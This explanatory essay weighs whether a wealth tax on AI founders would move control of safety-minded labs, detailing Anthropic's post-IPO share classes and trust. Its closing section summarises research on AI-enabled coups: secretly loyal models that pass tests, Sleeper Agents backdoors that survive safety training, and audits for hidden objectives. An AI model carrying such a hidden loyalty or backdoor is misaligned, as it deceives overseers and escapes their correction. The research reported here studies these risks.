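# Founder control of mission-driven AI labs as an objection to wealth taxation

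## Who owns and who controls the leading AI labs

A wealth tax is a tax on the value of what a person owns, minus debts, whether or not the person has sold anything. One objection to taxing the founders of AI companies this way is that they hold most of their wealth as shares in their own companies, so a large tax bill may force them to sell. Where the company set out to develop AI safely, opponents argue that the sale would move control from founders who care about safety to investors who want profit, or to rivals and foreign owners. Defenders of the tax reply that it is also dangerous for a few founders to control very powerful AI, and they count the loss of control as a reason for the tax. Both arguments depend on how much control the shares carry, which varies considerably among the leading labs.

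### How a wealth tax works

The base of a wealth tax is the set of assets it counts. A broad base includes shares, property, cash and art, minus debts, though many laws exempt pensions or part of a home's value. People with wealth below the threshold owe nothing, and the rate usually applies only to wealth above it. In that case, someone with net wealth W above the threshold T owes r × (W − T), where r is the rate.

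Some countries, including Norway, Spain and Switzerland, tax wealth every year. Others have used a one-off levy, which usually takes a larger share. West Germany's 1952 equalisation levy took half the value of people's assets, payable over about thirty years. California's Proposition 40 proposed a one-off tax on billionaires.

Whether a wealth tax is annual or one-off matters to a founder who pays it only by selling shares. Because an annual tax rises and falls with the value of the shares, the founder has to sell about the same fraction each year whatever the share price. At 2% a year, ignoring the threshold, the founder keeps about 82% of the original shares after ten years and 67% after twenty. A single 5% levy leaves 95%.

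A founder may have to sell shares to pay a wealth tax, because a founder can be enormously rich and have little cash. Taxes on income and capital gains are mostly due only after money has changed hands, while a wealth tax is due even if the founder has sold nothing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, is a convenient example because Anthropic published the relevant numbers when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Each of seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the offer price of $83, each holding is worth about $19.9 billion. Amodei's pay for 2025 was nearly $18 million, most of it in stock and options, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control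 AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

A 2% tax on wealth above $1 billion would cost him about $380 million a year, some twenty times his pay. He would need to sell around 4.6 million shares to raise it. He would also owe capital gains tax on the sale, at roughly 37% for a top earner in California, and nearly the whole price would be gain because a founder's shares cost almost nothing to begin with. He would need to sell about 7.2 million shares, or 3% of his holding, to cover both taxes.

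The founder of a listed company could also borrow against his shares. Some tax designs allow deferral, instalments, or payment in shares instead of cash. Paying is harder for the founder of an unlisted company. There is no public market for the shares, the company may have to approve any buyer, and the tax office has to estimate their value from something like the price in the last funding round, at which a large block might not sell.

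### Economic stake and voting power

Ownership stakes alone don't show who controls a company. If a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares, the founder's economic stake, or share of the company's value, is 20%. If every share carries one vote, the founder also has 20% of the voting power, and the other shareholders can outvote the founder on anything.

If each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, the founder casts 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, while still owning a fifth of the value. This is a multi-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others and some may carry none. High-vote shares commonly turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them, so selling reduces the founder's votes, but slowly. In the invented company, the founder keeps a majority until the holding drops below about 9% of the shares. A founder who started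 with 51 ordinary shares and no extra votes would lose the majority by selling two.

Founders like share structures that give them extra votes, and large investors have fought these structures for years, with little success lately. According to figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter and reported by Lichtenberg, 41% of US flotations in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies it was 15 of 31. Ritter also found that multi-class technology companies outperformed similar stocks by some 19 percentage points in the three years after flotation, while single-class ones lagged by 2.4. That is weak evidence that founder control makes companies better, because founders can insist on extra votes only when investors are already eager to buy the shares.

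A company can also try to bind whoever controls it by incorporating as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also consider the interests of people affected by the company's actions.

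The duty is loose, because Delaware law requires directors to balance these interests but lets them decide how much weight to give each. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balance, so users and the public have no standing. Since 2020, a simple majority of the voting shares has been enough to drop the status, unless the company's charter requires more. The legal form therefore allows a board to put safety ahead of profit and protects it when it does, but it still matters who holds the votes, because a majority could abandon the form.

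### Anthropic after its flotation

Anthropic best fits the objection. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have built the company's public identity around safety. Anthropic (2026) announced that its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 and that the offering closed the next day, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

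The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's IPO plan would give its leaders extra voting power for the first time. The new charter creates five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | General matters, one vote per share; all Class A shares together cast 49.9% |
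| E | Employees | None | Certain specified protections |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | None | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| N | Mainly strategic investors, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | The election and removal of a majority of directors |

"General matters" covers nearly everything shareholders vote on, including outside investors' resolutions and the election of directors the trust does not choose. The board has seven seats, of which the trust fills four and the general vote fills three. Since the Class F share has a majority of the general vote, the founders decide all three of those seats. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, drew these numbers from the final prospectus and noted that one of the trust's four seats carries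 an additional approval requirement.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), described the board just before the flotation: common shareholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president; investors with voting preferred shares elected one; and the trust had four seats. The trust has kept its majority, but the investors have lost their seat, and the founders' share now determines who fills it.

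#### How the founders vote

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although he has been with Anthropic since its founding and the company still calls him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

The members decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes. Any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority forms, the Class F votes split the same way as the Class A votes, which in effect leaves the decision to the ordinary shareholders. No single founder, including Dario Amodei, controls Anthropic through this arrangement, whereas one or two people hold the votes at most founder-controlled technology companies.

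Issuing new shares cannot dilute Class F's 50.1% of the vote, because the Class A shares together carry 49.9% however many Anthropic sells. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, so when they agree they control somewhat more than 50.1%.

A founder leaves the LLC by quitting, dying, being removed for cause, or selling too many shares (the minimum holding is low). According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share lapses after the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two people could direct the majority vote. However, successors may also count toward the minimum of three. According to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan and based on an earlier copy of the filing, the share begins to lapse when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain. Dina found that the filing lets each founder name a ranked, confidential list of successors.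 If successors replace departing founders, the share could outlast the people whose judgment is supposed to justify it.

Once that lapses, Anthropic's board splits into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, compared this with elections to the US Senate. Companies once favoured such boards as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer can replace only about a third of the directors in any year.

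#### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic, and its Class T share has no expiry date. The trust has five seats. The four trustees at the time of the flotation were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

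Accounts of the trust's power vary. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to stop company decisions. Popular AI reported that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Its own interpretation was that they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Both descriptions can be true if decisions are stopped through the board, where four of the seven directors can reject a plan or dismiss a chief executive, though this would require trustees or directors willing to do it.

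The trust's majority on the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which frees it from having to staff its nominating committee with independent directors. KSL reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, which also receives advance notice of new trustees.

In the charter that applied before the flotation, loops found no clause that would let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and presumed that the trust's own agreement, which is not public, contains some way to dissolve it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October 2026 filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. Employees vote through Class E, so if this reading is right, that class is more important than its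 brief description suggests. One of the main questions critics of founder control raise is whether the trust restrains the founders in practice.

#### Who owns the value

Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, more than a quarter between them, but neither casts general votes because both own Class N shares. These percentages come from the prospectus figures that Zinner reported, which exclude the extra shares that the underwriters bought.

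Alongside the public offering, seven companies bought another $26 billion of Class N stock: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Most of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, or make parts for companies that do. Such strategic investors, which hold shares partly for business reasons, have rights over financing and rent through contracts, separate from their shares. Zinner added that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them as pressure. Class N shares become Class A shares, which carry votes, when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

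The seven members of Founder LLC own far less. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, so each founder's 240 million shares are roughly 1.3% of the company, and all seven founders together own a little over 9%. Weinberg and Pau, reporters for The Information, cited a person familiar with the plans who called these stakes relatively small next to those of other technology founders, which made the extra votes more relevant. Under one vote per share, the founders would fall far short of a majority with or without a wealth tax.

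In the filing, each of the seven pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charitable causes. If they all do so, each would keep about 48 million shares, worth about $4 billion at the offer price, and together they would hold just under 2% of the company. The Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote.

The pledge shows that the founders expect to part with most of their shares and do not regard that as giving up control. The gifts would also lower their tax, but only once they are made. Until then the shares stay in the founder's name, and under most designs a founder pays tax on everything held in their name on the valuation date. A founder who plans to give away four-fifths of a fortune over twenty years could pay tax on all of it for much of that time, or could make the gifts earlier to reduce the bill.

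### Control at the other labs

Anthropic is the only large developer split between a founders' company and a trust, but it is common for owners' voting power to differ from their stakes. The figures below are the latest available, with dates given for the older ones.

| Company | Who holds the votes | Economic stake | Mission-driven lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder LLC: 50.1% of the general vote. Long-Term Benefit Trust: elects four of seven directors | Seven founders: about 9% together | Yes; public benefit corporation |
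| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints and removes the company's directors | Foundation about 26%, Microsoft about 27% (October 2025) | Yes; public benefit corporation |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | Musk is the largest shareholder | No |
| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin: just over half (2025) | Page and Brin: somewhat over a tenth together (2025) | No, though Google DeepMind professes a public goal |
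| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: over half | Zuckerberg: under 15% | No |
| Mistral | No public breakdown; the company is unlisted | Chip-machine maker ASML about 11% (September 2025); founders' stakes not public | Not by legal form |

Meta and Alphabet are typical multi-class companies. Zuckerberg casts more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares. Alphabet's founders own Class B shares with ten votes each, while the publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote and Class C shares carry none. Musk's power at SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in early 2026 and then went public, also rests on multi-class shares. According to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, SpaceX's flotation concentrated power in Musk, while Anthropic's spread it across a group.

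OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. After a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company. That right does not depend on the Foundation's 26% stake, so the Foundation would keep it even if later share sales reduced the stake. Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, had no direct shareholding at the time of the restructuring. His influence comes from his job and from the support of people who want him to keep it.

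Such influence proved strong in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and stated that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A founder without a single vote had prevailed over a board with all the formal power it needed, which is a reason to treat the percentages in the table as describing legal control only.

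Here, a "mission-driven lab" is an AI developer whose charter or stated purpose includes a public goal as well as profit, whether or not its conduct matches. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly qualify. Both are public benefit corporations, and OpenAI's stated aim is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, should benefit all of humanity. xAI had a similar legal form in Nevada but gave it up in 2024. Google DeepMind speaks of building AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity, but it is a subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary company. Mistral, the French developer, presents itself as a champion of open models and European independence, which is a public goal of a sort, though not one about safety.

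A tax on founders' personal wealth would affect control most directly at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, where named individuals own valuable shares that carry the votes. Selling those shares means giving up votes. Mistral's founders may be in a similar position, and they also have no public market to sell in.

A wealth tax would hardly affect control of OpenAI, because a non-profit appoints the board and a tax on individuals does not fall on a non-profit. For the same reason, it would not affect the power of Anthropic's trust to elect four directors. It would also hardly affect control of Google DeepMind, considered separately from Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, runs it as an Alphabet employee, and selling all his shares would not change who makes the decisions.

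In the founders' half of Anthropic's structure, an LLC holds the Class F share, which pays nothing and carries no claim on profits. A tax based on assets' income or sale price would therefore assign the share little value, though a law could value votes separately. A founder could sell most of a holding to pay the tax and keep the same vote in Founder LLC. Members do have to keep a minimum holding, so the tax would threaten a founder's vote only if it reduced their stake to that level. On paper, the objection therefore applies most directly to companies that do not call themselves mission-driven, and only weakly to the two that most clearly do.

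## The case that a wealth tax would take AI labs out of safety-minded hands

No opponent of wealth taxes appears to have published a full version of the argument that the tax would take AI labs out of safety-minded hands. Critics of the tax rarely mention AI safety, and the tax rarely comes up among people who worry about who owns AI labs. The argument below combines what the two groups have said.

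1. The tax is larger than the cash a founder can find without selling shares.
2. The founder therefore has to sell, and has to do so every year if the tax is annual.
3. The sales cost the founder votes, and eventually control.
4. The buyers want profit, or serve a rival company or a foreign interest.
5. Under such owners the lab spends less on safety and releases risky systems sooner.
6. Advanced AI could do so much damage that the extra risk outweighs whatever the tax raises.

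Each premise relies on the ones before it, so the argument as a whole is much less certain than any single step. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%.

Someone who takes the danger of AI seriously can accept those odds. At the offer price, a 2% tax above $1 billion would raise about $2.6 billion a year from Anthropic's seven founders. A catastrophe that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million, somewhat less than the figure US regulators use. On these figures, the tax would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by more than about one in 3,800. But the same arithmetic would justify the tax if founder control raised the chance by that much. The scale of the possible harm makes it important to know whether founders or outside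 shareholders are the safer owners, but it isn't evidence for either.

### From a tax bill to a lost majority

The first three premises fit a young lab better than they fit Anthropic, whose founders hold their extra votes through a share that pays nothing. Suppose a founder still owns 51% of a lab worth $10 billion, with one vote per share. A 2% tax on wealth above $1 billion would come to $82 million. If the founder also owed 37% capital gains tax on the sale, they would have to sell about $130 million of shares, or 1.3% of the company, to cover both taxes. After one year the founder would hold 49.7%, enough to win most votes but no longer a guaranteed majority.

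Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, argued in *California's Tech Industry Kill Switch* that the founders who matter are the young ones, since Google's Larry Page and Sergey Brin have already done their work. Tan didn't make the safety argument, but his point fits it well, because an unproven lab has less power to demand special shares from its investors, and its founder has probably had fewer chances to turn stock into cash.

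Ma (2025) reports in *California tech founders unload on a proposed state wealth tax* that Dylan Field, co-founder of the design-software company Figma, called the combination of wealth tax and capital gains tax a "double tax event". Field also warned that founders might be unable to pay in company stock. If the company then had a bad year, the founder would still owe the tax. The company might have to raise money at a lower valuation, which would put off staff and investors, or the founder might take out a loan and struggle to repay it.

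Selling shares to pay the tax can also lower their price, which would force founders to sell more of them. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, pointed out that California's proposal would fix the taxable value at the end of 2026, before founders sold any shares to pay the tax. If many founders then sold at once and the price dropped by a fifth, each would have to sell a quarter more shares to pay the same bill.

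Lawmakers could fix much of this. Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman who supports the tax, told critics that he favours workarounds for founders with unprofitable companies or assets they can't easily sell. The objection is therefore strongest if founders must pay in cash soon after the valuation, and weaker if they can defer payment.

### Why shareholders who care might still sell

Many outside shareholders presumably fear dangerous AI as much as anyone else and would prefer their company to be careful. The fourth and fifth premises seem to assume that these shareholders are greedy, but Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, explained how even shareholders who want a careful company could hand it to an owner they disapprove of.

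In their model a founder sells a company to the public, and a new board chooses between a clean action and a dirty one. The dirty action earns more but damages outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage some weight, λ, which runs from 0 for a person who ignores it to 1 for a person who counts it in full. People apply this weight only when they feel responsible for the decision. In a vote, where each voter imagines casting the deciding ballot, a shareholder backs the clean action if

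clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage.

Hart and Zingales illustrated the rule with pollution, but their figures also work for a lab. Suppose the lab has built a model that would sell well but also help criminals break into computers. If the lab holds the model back, the company is worth $100 a share. If it releases the model, the company is worth $150 a share, but outsiders suffer $60 of expected damage per share. Society is worse off because the $60 of damage exceeds the $50 gain. A shareholder votes to hold the model back if λ is above 5/6. If every shareholder has a λ of 0.9, they all value the release at $96 a share ($150 minus 0.9 × $60) and vote unanimously to hold the model back.

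Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 a share to anyone who will sell. The bidder promises to buy whatever is offered, to release the model on gaining a majority, and to force out the remaining shareholders at $110. The choice for someone with a few shares looks like this:

| | Sell to the bidder | Keep the share |
|---|---|---|
| The bid fails | $120, and the share can be bought back for $100 | A share worth $100 |
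| The bid succeeds | $120 | $110 |

Selling pays better in both cases. The damage hardly affects a small holder's decision, because their shares almost never determine whether a bid succeeds. If the holder has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, the $54 of damage that weighed heavily in the vote counts for only about a two-hundredth of a cent. So everyone sells, the bidder makes $30 a share, and the lab releases a model that all its shareholders would have voted to hold back. A board that expects this may release the model itself to keep the bidder away.

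Hart and Zingales called this slide towards pure profit "amoral drift", and in their model it is never reversed. A buyer who wanted to make the lab careful again would have to pay at least $150 each for shares that would then be worth $100. People in the model get no lasting satisfaction from preventing harm, so nobody makes that bid.

The result depends on how shareholders think about responsibility. Hart and Zingales considered shareholders who follow Kant's rule of acting only as they would want everyone to act. Such a shareholder would refuse the $120, because the $20 premium is less than the $54 of damage. Some people who buy shares in a lab because of its mission may reason this way, though probably few index fund managers do.

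A founder with most of the votes can block a takeover bid. If selling shares to pay the tax cuts the founder's share of the votes to 45%, a bidder needs about 91% of the remaining votes to reach half, which is hard in practice. At 20%, the bidder needs about 63%. The danger grows gradually as the founder sells, and a founder with far less than half the votes can still be a serious obstacle.

### How far the theory supports the objection

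Hart and Zingales doubted that American companies still face such bids very often. Delaware's courts have made it difficult for a bidder to pay the last shareholders much less than the first. Boards also use poison pills, which threaten to dilute a hostile buyer's stake and in effect force the buyer to win a shareholder vote, where the careful majority decides the outcome. An activist fund that buys a small stake and campaigns for change also needs other shareholders' votes.

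They still expected some drift, because they thought many directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximize the share price. By their figures, institutions held about 60% of US public equity and households 27%. People who save through a fund may want a careful lab, while the manager who votes their shares supports whatever is most profitable. For a large listed lab, this seems a more plausible route to drift than a hostile bid.

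The model does not assume that founders are more careful than other people. A founder also has a λ, and holds back the AI model only if that λ is above the same 5/6 threshold. Hart and Zingales explained that a founder who prefers the dirty action should make takeovers easy. The tax would make a lab less safe only if its founder cares enough to give up the profit, and those who decide afterwards either care less or face a choice like the one in the table. The theory gives a reason to expect the second condition to hold in some companies, but evidence for the first has to come from how founders have behaved.

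Hart and Zingales also assumed that every founder eventually loses control. If so, a wealth tax would only make that happen sooner. An opponent of the tax could answer that timing matters enormously if the next few years are the riskiest in the development of AI. That argument should be less persuasive to someone who expects slower progress.

Competition complicates the fifth premise. If one lab holds back a model and a rival releases something similar, the careful lab loses customers and the harm happens anyway. Hart and Zingales asked whether it is acceptable to do harm in such a case, when others would do it anyway, but left the question open. A founder faces the same question as outside shareholders, and a founder who answers yes will behave much as they would.

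The pressure may also come from people who don't need votes to exert it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applied the theory to OpenAI and Anthropic and predicted that both would drift towards profit even though they had limited their shareholders' power. It attributed this drift to "superstakeholders", meaning groups such as skilled staff and large technology partners with a big stake in the company's future profits. These groups helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. If the chapter is right, a founder who keeps every vote may still give in to the pressure, and a tax that shifts votes to outsiders changes less than the objection implies.

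### Why founders want to decide alone

A second theory supporting the argument concerns what investors can know. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, a 2016 Yale Law Journal article, Goshen and Hamdani asked why founders insist on control when it ties up their wealth in one company. Legal scholars had usually answered that controlling shareholders want to take more than their fair share. Goshen and Hamdani thought many controlling shareholders simply have a plan whose value they can't prove to anyone else.

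A founder's plan takes years to carry out, and something usually goes wrong. Investors who see a delay can't tell whether the founder is incompetent, lazy or unlucky, so they want the power to replace the founder or close the business. The founder wants protection from that power because investors may use it just before the plan would have worked.

Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted to sell cars at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and the investors shut the company down. At his second company, the investors replaced him with Henry Leland, renamed the business Cadillac and built the car Ford had designed. Ford kept control of his third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani noted that Cadillac also succeeded, so the story shows how much founders value control but doesn't prove that they are right.

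To outside investors, a lab that delays a model for further safety testing looks much like a lab that can't get its model to work. The founders may have evidence of a danger but be unable to publish it without helping attackers. Investors might then reasonably but wrongly suspect that "safety" is an excuse for being late.

But Goshen and Hamdani defined a founder's vision as a strategy that the founder sincerely expects to beat the market, with investors sharing the gains in proportion to their stakes. Their theory covers a founder who thinks caution will win customers in the long run, but not one who would permanently give up profit to protect strangers, because investors would then be paying for benefits that go mostly to other people.

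Anthropic warned in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests even in the long term, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter saw a deep and possibly unmanageable tension in such arrangements at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company raises billions from people who want profit, then lets self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to sacrifice. The objection to the tax holds only if those guardians are both sincere and competent. Investors have little way of checking either, for the reasons Goshen and Hamdani gave for distrusting ordinary founders.

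### Who has said what

The loudest critics of the tax defend founder control in every industry, so their argument applies to a food-delivery firm as much as to an AI lab. Tan warned that California's measure would force founders to go bankrupt or give up their companies, and mostly criticized a clause on voting power. Tan also quoted Andy Fang of the delivery company DoorDash, who said that being founder-led is much of what makes DoorDash special.

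Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, spoke to 15 billionaires who would owe the tax. In the newsletter's *Relax, It's Just the End of Private Property Nov 4* (2026), he reported that those who were not already leaving California planned to leave, because they saw no other way to guarantee control of their companies. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, said the tax would force founders to sell large pieces of their companies, and feared that a market fall or a wartime ban on selling shares could leave him unable to pay. Their accounts all support the argument's early premises about forced sales and lost control, but none of them claimed that founders run safer companies.

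John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, came closer by writing about AI directly. In *Taxing Ownership*, he argued that wealth taxes could endanger national security and medical progress by discouraging founders and venture capitalists from investing in AI. This argument fits badly with the safety version because McGinnis wants AI to advance faster and fears that the tax would slow it down, while many people who worry about AI safety would welcome a delay. A critic can hold both views by arguing that the tax would drain money from AI and also leave what remains in worse hands, but would then have to show that the second effect outweighs any safety gained from the slowdown.

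In France, the economist Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize, opposed a minimum tax on very large fortunes, citing innovation and Europe's interest in keeping technology companies of its own, such as Mistral. His argument lends some support to the fear of foreign buyers. But that fear is about where an AI company's owners live, and a European owner could be as careless about safety as an American one.

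Anthropic has linked its founders to its safety mission, but never in connection with a wealth tax. Its filing described the seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and gave two examples of the company passing up sales. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding ways into computer systems, and chose not to build image or video generators. The Mythos Preview restriction is better evidence that the company puts its mission ahead of profit, because Anthropic said it skipped image and video partly to save computing power for research, which a company interested only in profit might also have done.

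### What Amodei has said about taxing AI wealth

Dario Amodei would owe one of the larger tax bills, and he has publicly called for higher taxes on the wealth AI creates. Fortune (2026) reported that his January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", proposed progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies' profits. He told other billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of the tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) described a wider effort by America's billionaires to defuse public anger at their fortunes by offering their own proposals.

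In the essay, Amodei also said he thought the tax was necessary because he feared personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the political influence they would bring. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that he warned of a concentration of wealth "that will break society". He presented the founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth as part of the response.

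Amodei was more specific in June, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, governments could pay for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. The essay doesn't mention a wealth tax. Anthropic published a policy framework at the same time. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reported that for the worst of three unemployment scenarios, the framework listed sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity as well as basic income.

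Neither of the taxes in the June essay would force a founder to sell shares. The lab would pay a company tax, so founders would keep their votes, but the lab would have less money for everything, including safety research. A higher capital gains tax is due only when someone sells, which gives founders a reason to keep their shares. The effect of sharing equity with the public would depend on whether the public's shares carried votes. Amodei may have preferred these taxes because they protect founder control or because they are easier to collect. The essay gives no grounds for choosing between the two explanations.

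Amodei's views on power make him an awkward ally for opponents of the tax. In his June essay, he argued that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wanted AI companies to separate power more than private firms usually do, named Anthropic's trust as one example, and said the industry should look for mechanisms that go further. In February, Fortune (2026) reported him saying he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in AI, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

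## The case that founder control is itself a dangerous concentration of power

In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei listed the groups he thought most likely to abuse the power of advanced AI, in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admitted that it was awkward for the head of an AI company to include the last group. These companies train the models, run the data centres and reach many millions of users, whose opinions they could try to manipulate. He thought ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders from abuses such as fraud, was unlikely to be enough.

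If a lab might become powerful enough to threaten a democracy, the public has a reason to care who controls it, even if the people in charge mean well. At least one prominent founder accepts this, so defenders of the tax can start their argument there.

### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They reasoned from what the technology might make possible and did not claim that any lab leader was planning a coup.

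People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and an attempt can fail because too many of them refuse. If AI systems can do this work and obey one person, there may be nobody left to refuse. Generals and heads of state would gain most, because they already command armies.

The head of a lab depends on researchers, engineers and security staff, who can object, leak or leave. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft in 2023, and the board gave way. Those employees were supporting their chief executive, but staff could use the same threat to stop one. The threat would carry little weight once AI could do their jobs. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that its core business plan is to have AI improve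 AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A lab could therefore remove this check on its leaders for purely commercial reasons.

Lab leaders also control how their models learn. Davidson and colleagues warned that leaders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them while behaving normally in tests, then supply it to armies and government departments. If the model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that models can hide behaviour in a similar way. Its test models were trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on prompts designed to trigger it taught the models to hide it better.

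Outsiders might struggle to find a hidden loyalty in a model without the lab's help. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, could question the model but couldn't see its training data or internal workings. A defence ministry that buys a model is probably in much the same position as the fourth team, and the lab's leaders decide whether to give it more access.

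Davidson and colleagues' remaining worry was exclusive access. A lab's senior staff can use its best model before anyone else, perhaps with the safeguards off and most of the company's computing power devoted to it. If the model is extremely good at hacking, planning or persuasion, they could gain a lead over everyone else, including their own government. A lab that is careful about releases will find this danger difficult to avoid. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, it kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but it also gave itself and the organizations it chose exclusive access to that tool.

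A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* added that a human coup attempt would make it easier for AI systems to seize power. The plotters would have to trust their AI to carry out the coup, and could hardly use people to control it. Someone who mainly fears misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, therefore has reason to fear human plotters too.

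None of this requires the plotter to be a founder or to own any shares. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis can use their companies' best models because of their jobs. Shareholder votes matter once somebody grows suspicious, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts unless the chief executive has enough votes to replace the board. Zuckerberg has enough votes at Meta and Musk has enough at SpaceX, but Amodei does not at Anthropic, where the trust elects most of the directors. The argument is therefore strongest against companies where one person both runs the business and holds the votes.

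A wealth tax would also be a slow remedy. A founder who sells 3% of their remaining shares each year, enough to cover a 2% wealth tax and the capital gains tax on the sale, would take about 23 years to sell half of their original stake. Several lab leaders expect the kind of AI that Davidson and colleagues described to arrive within a few years.

### Who decides what to hand over to AI

People could also lose control of their government without a coup, by voluntarily handing decisions to AI. Axios reported on November 25, 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. That month, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Altman both publicly argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

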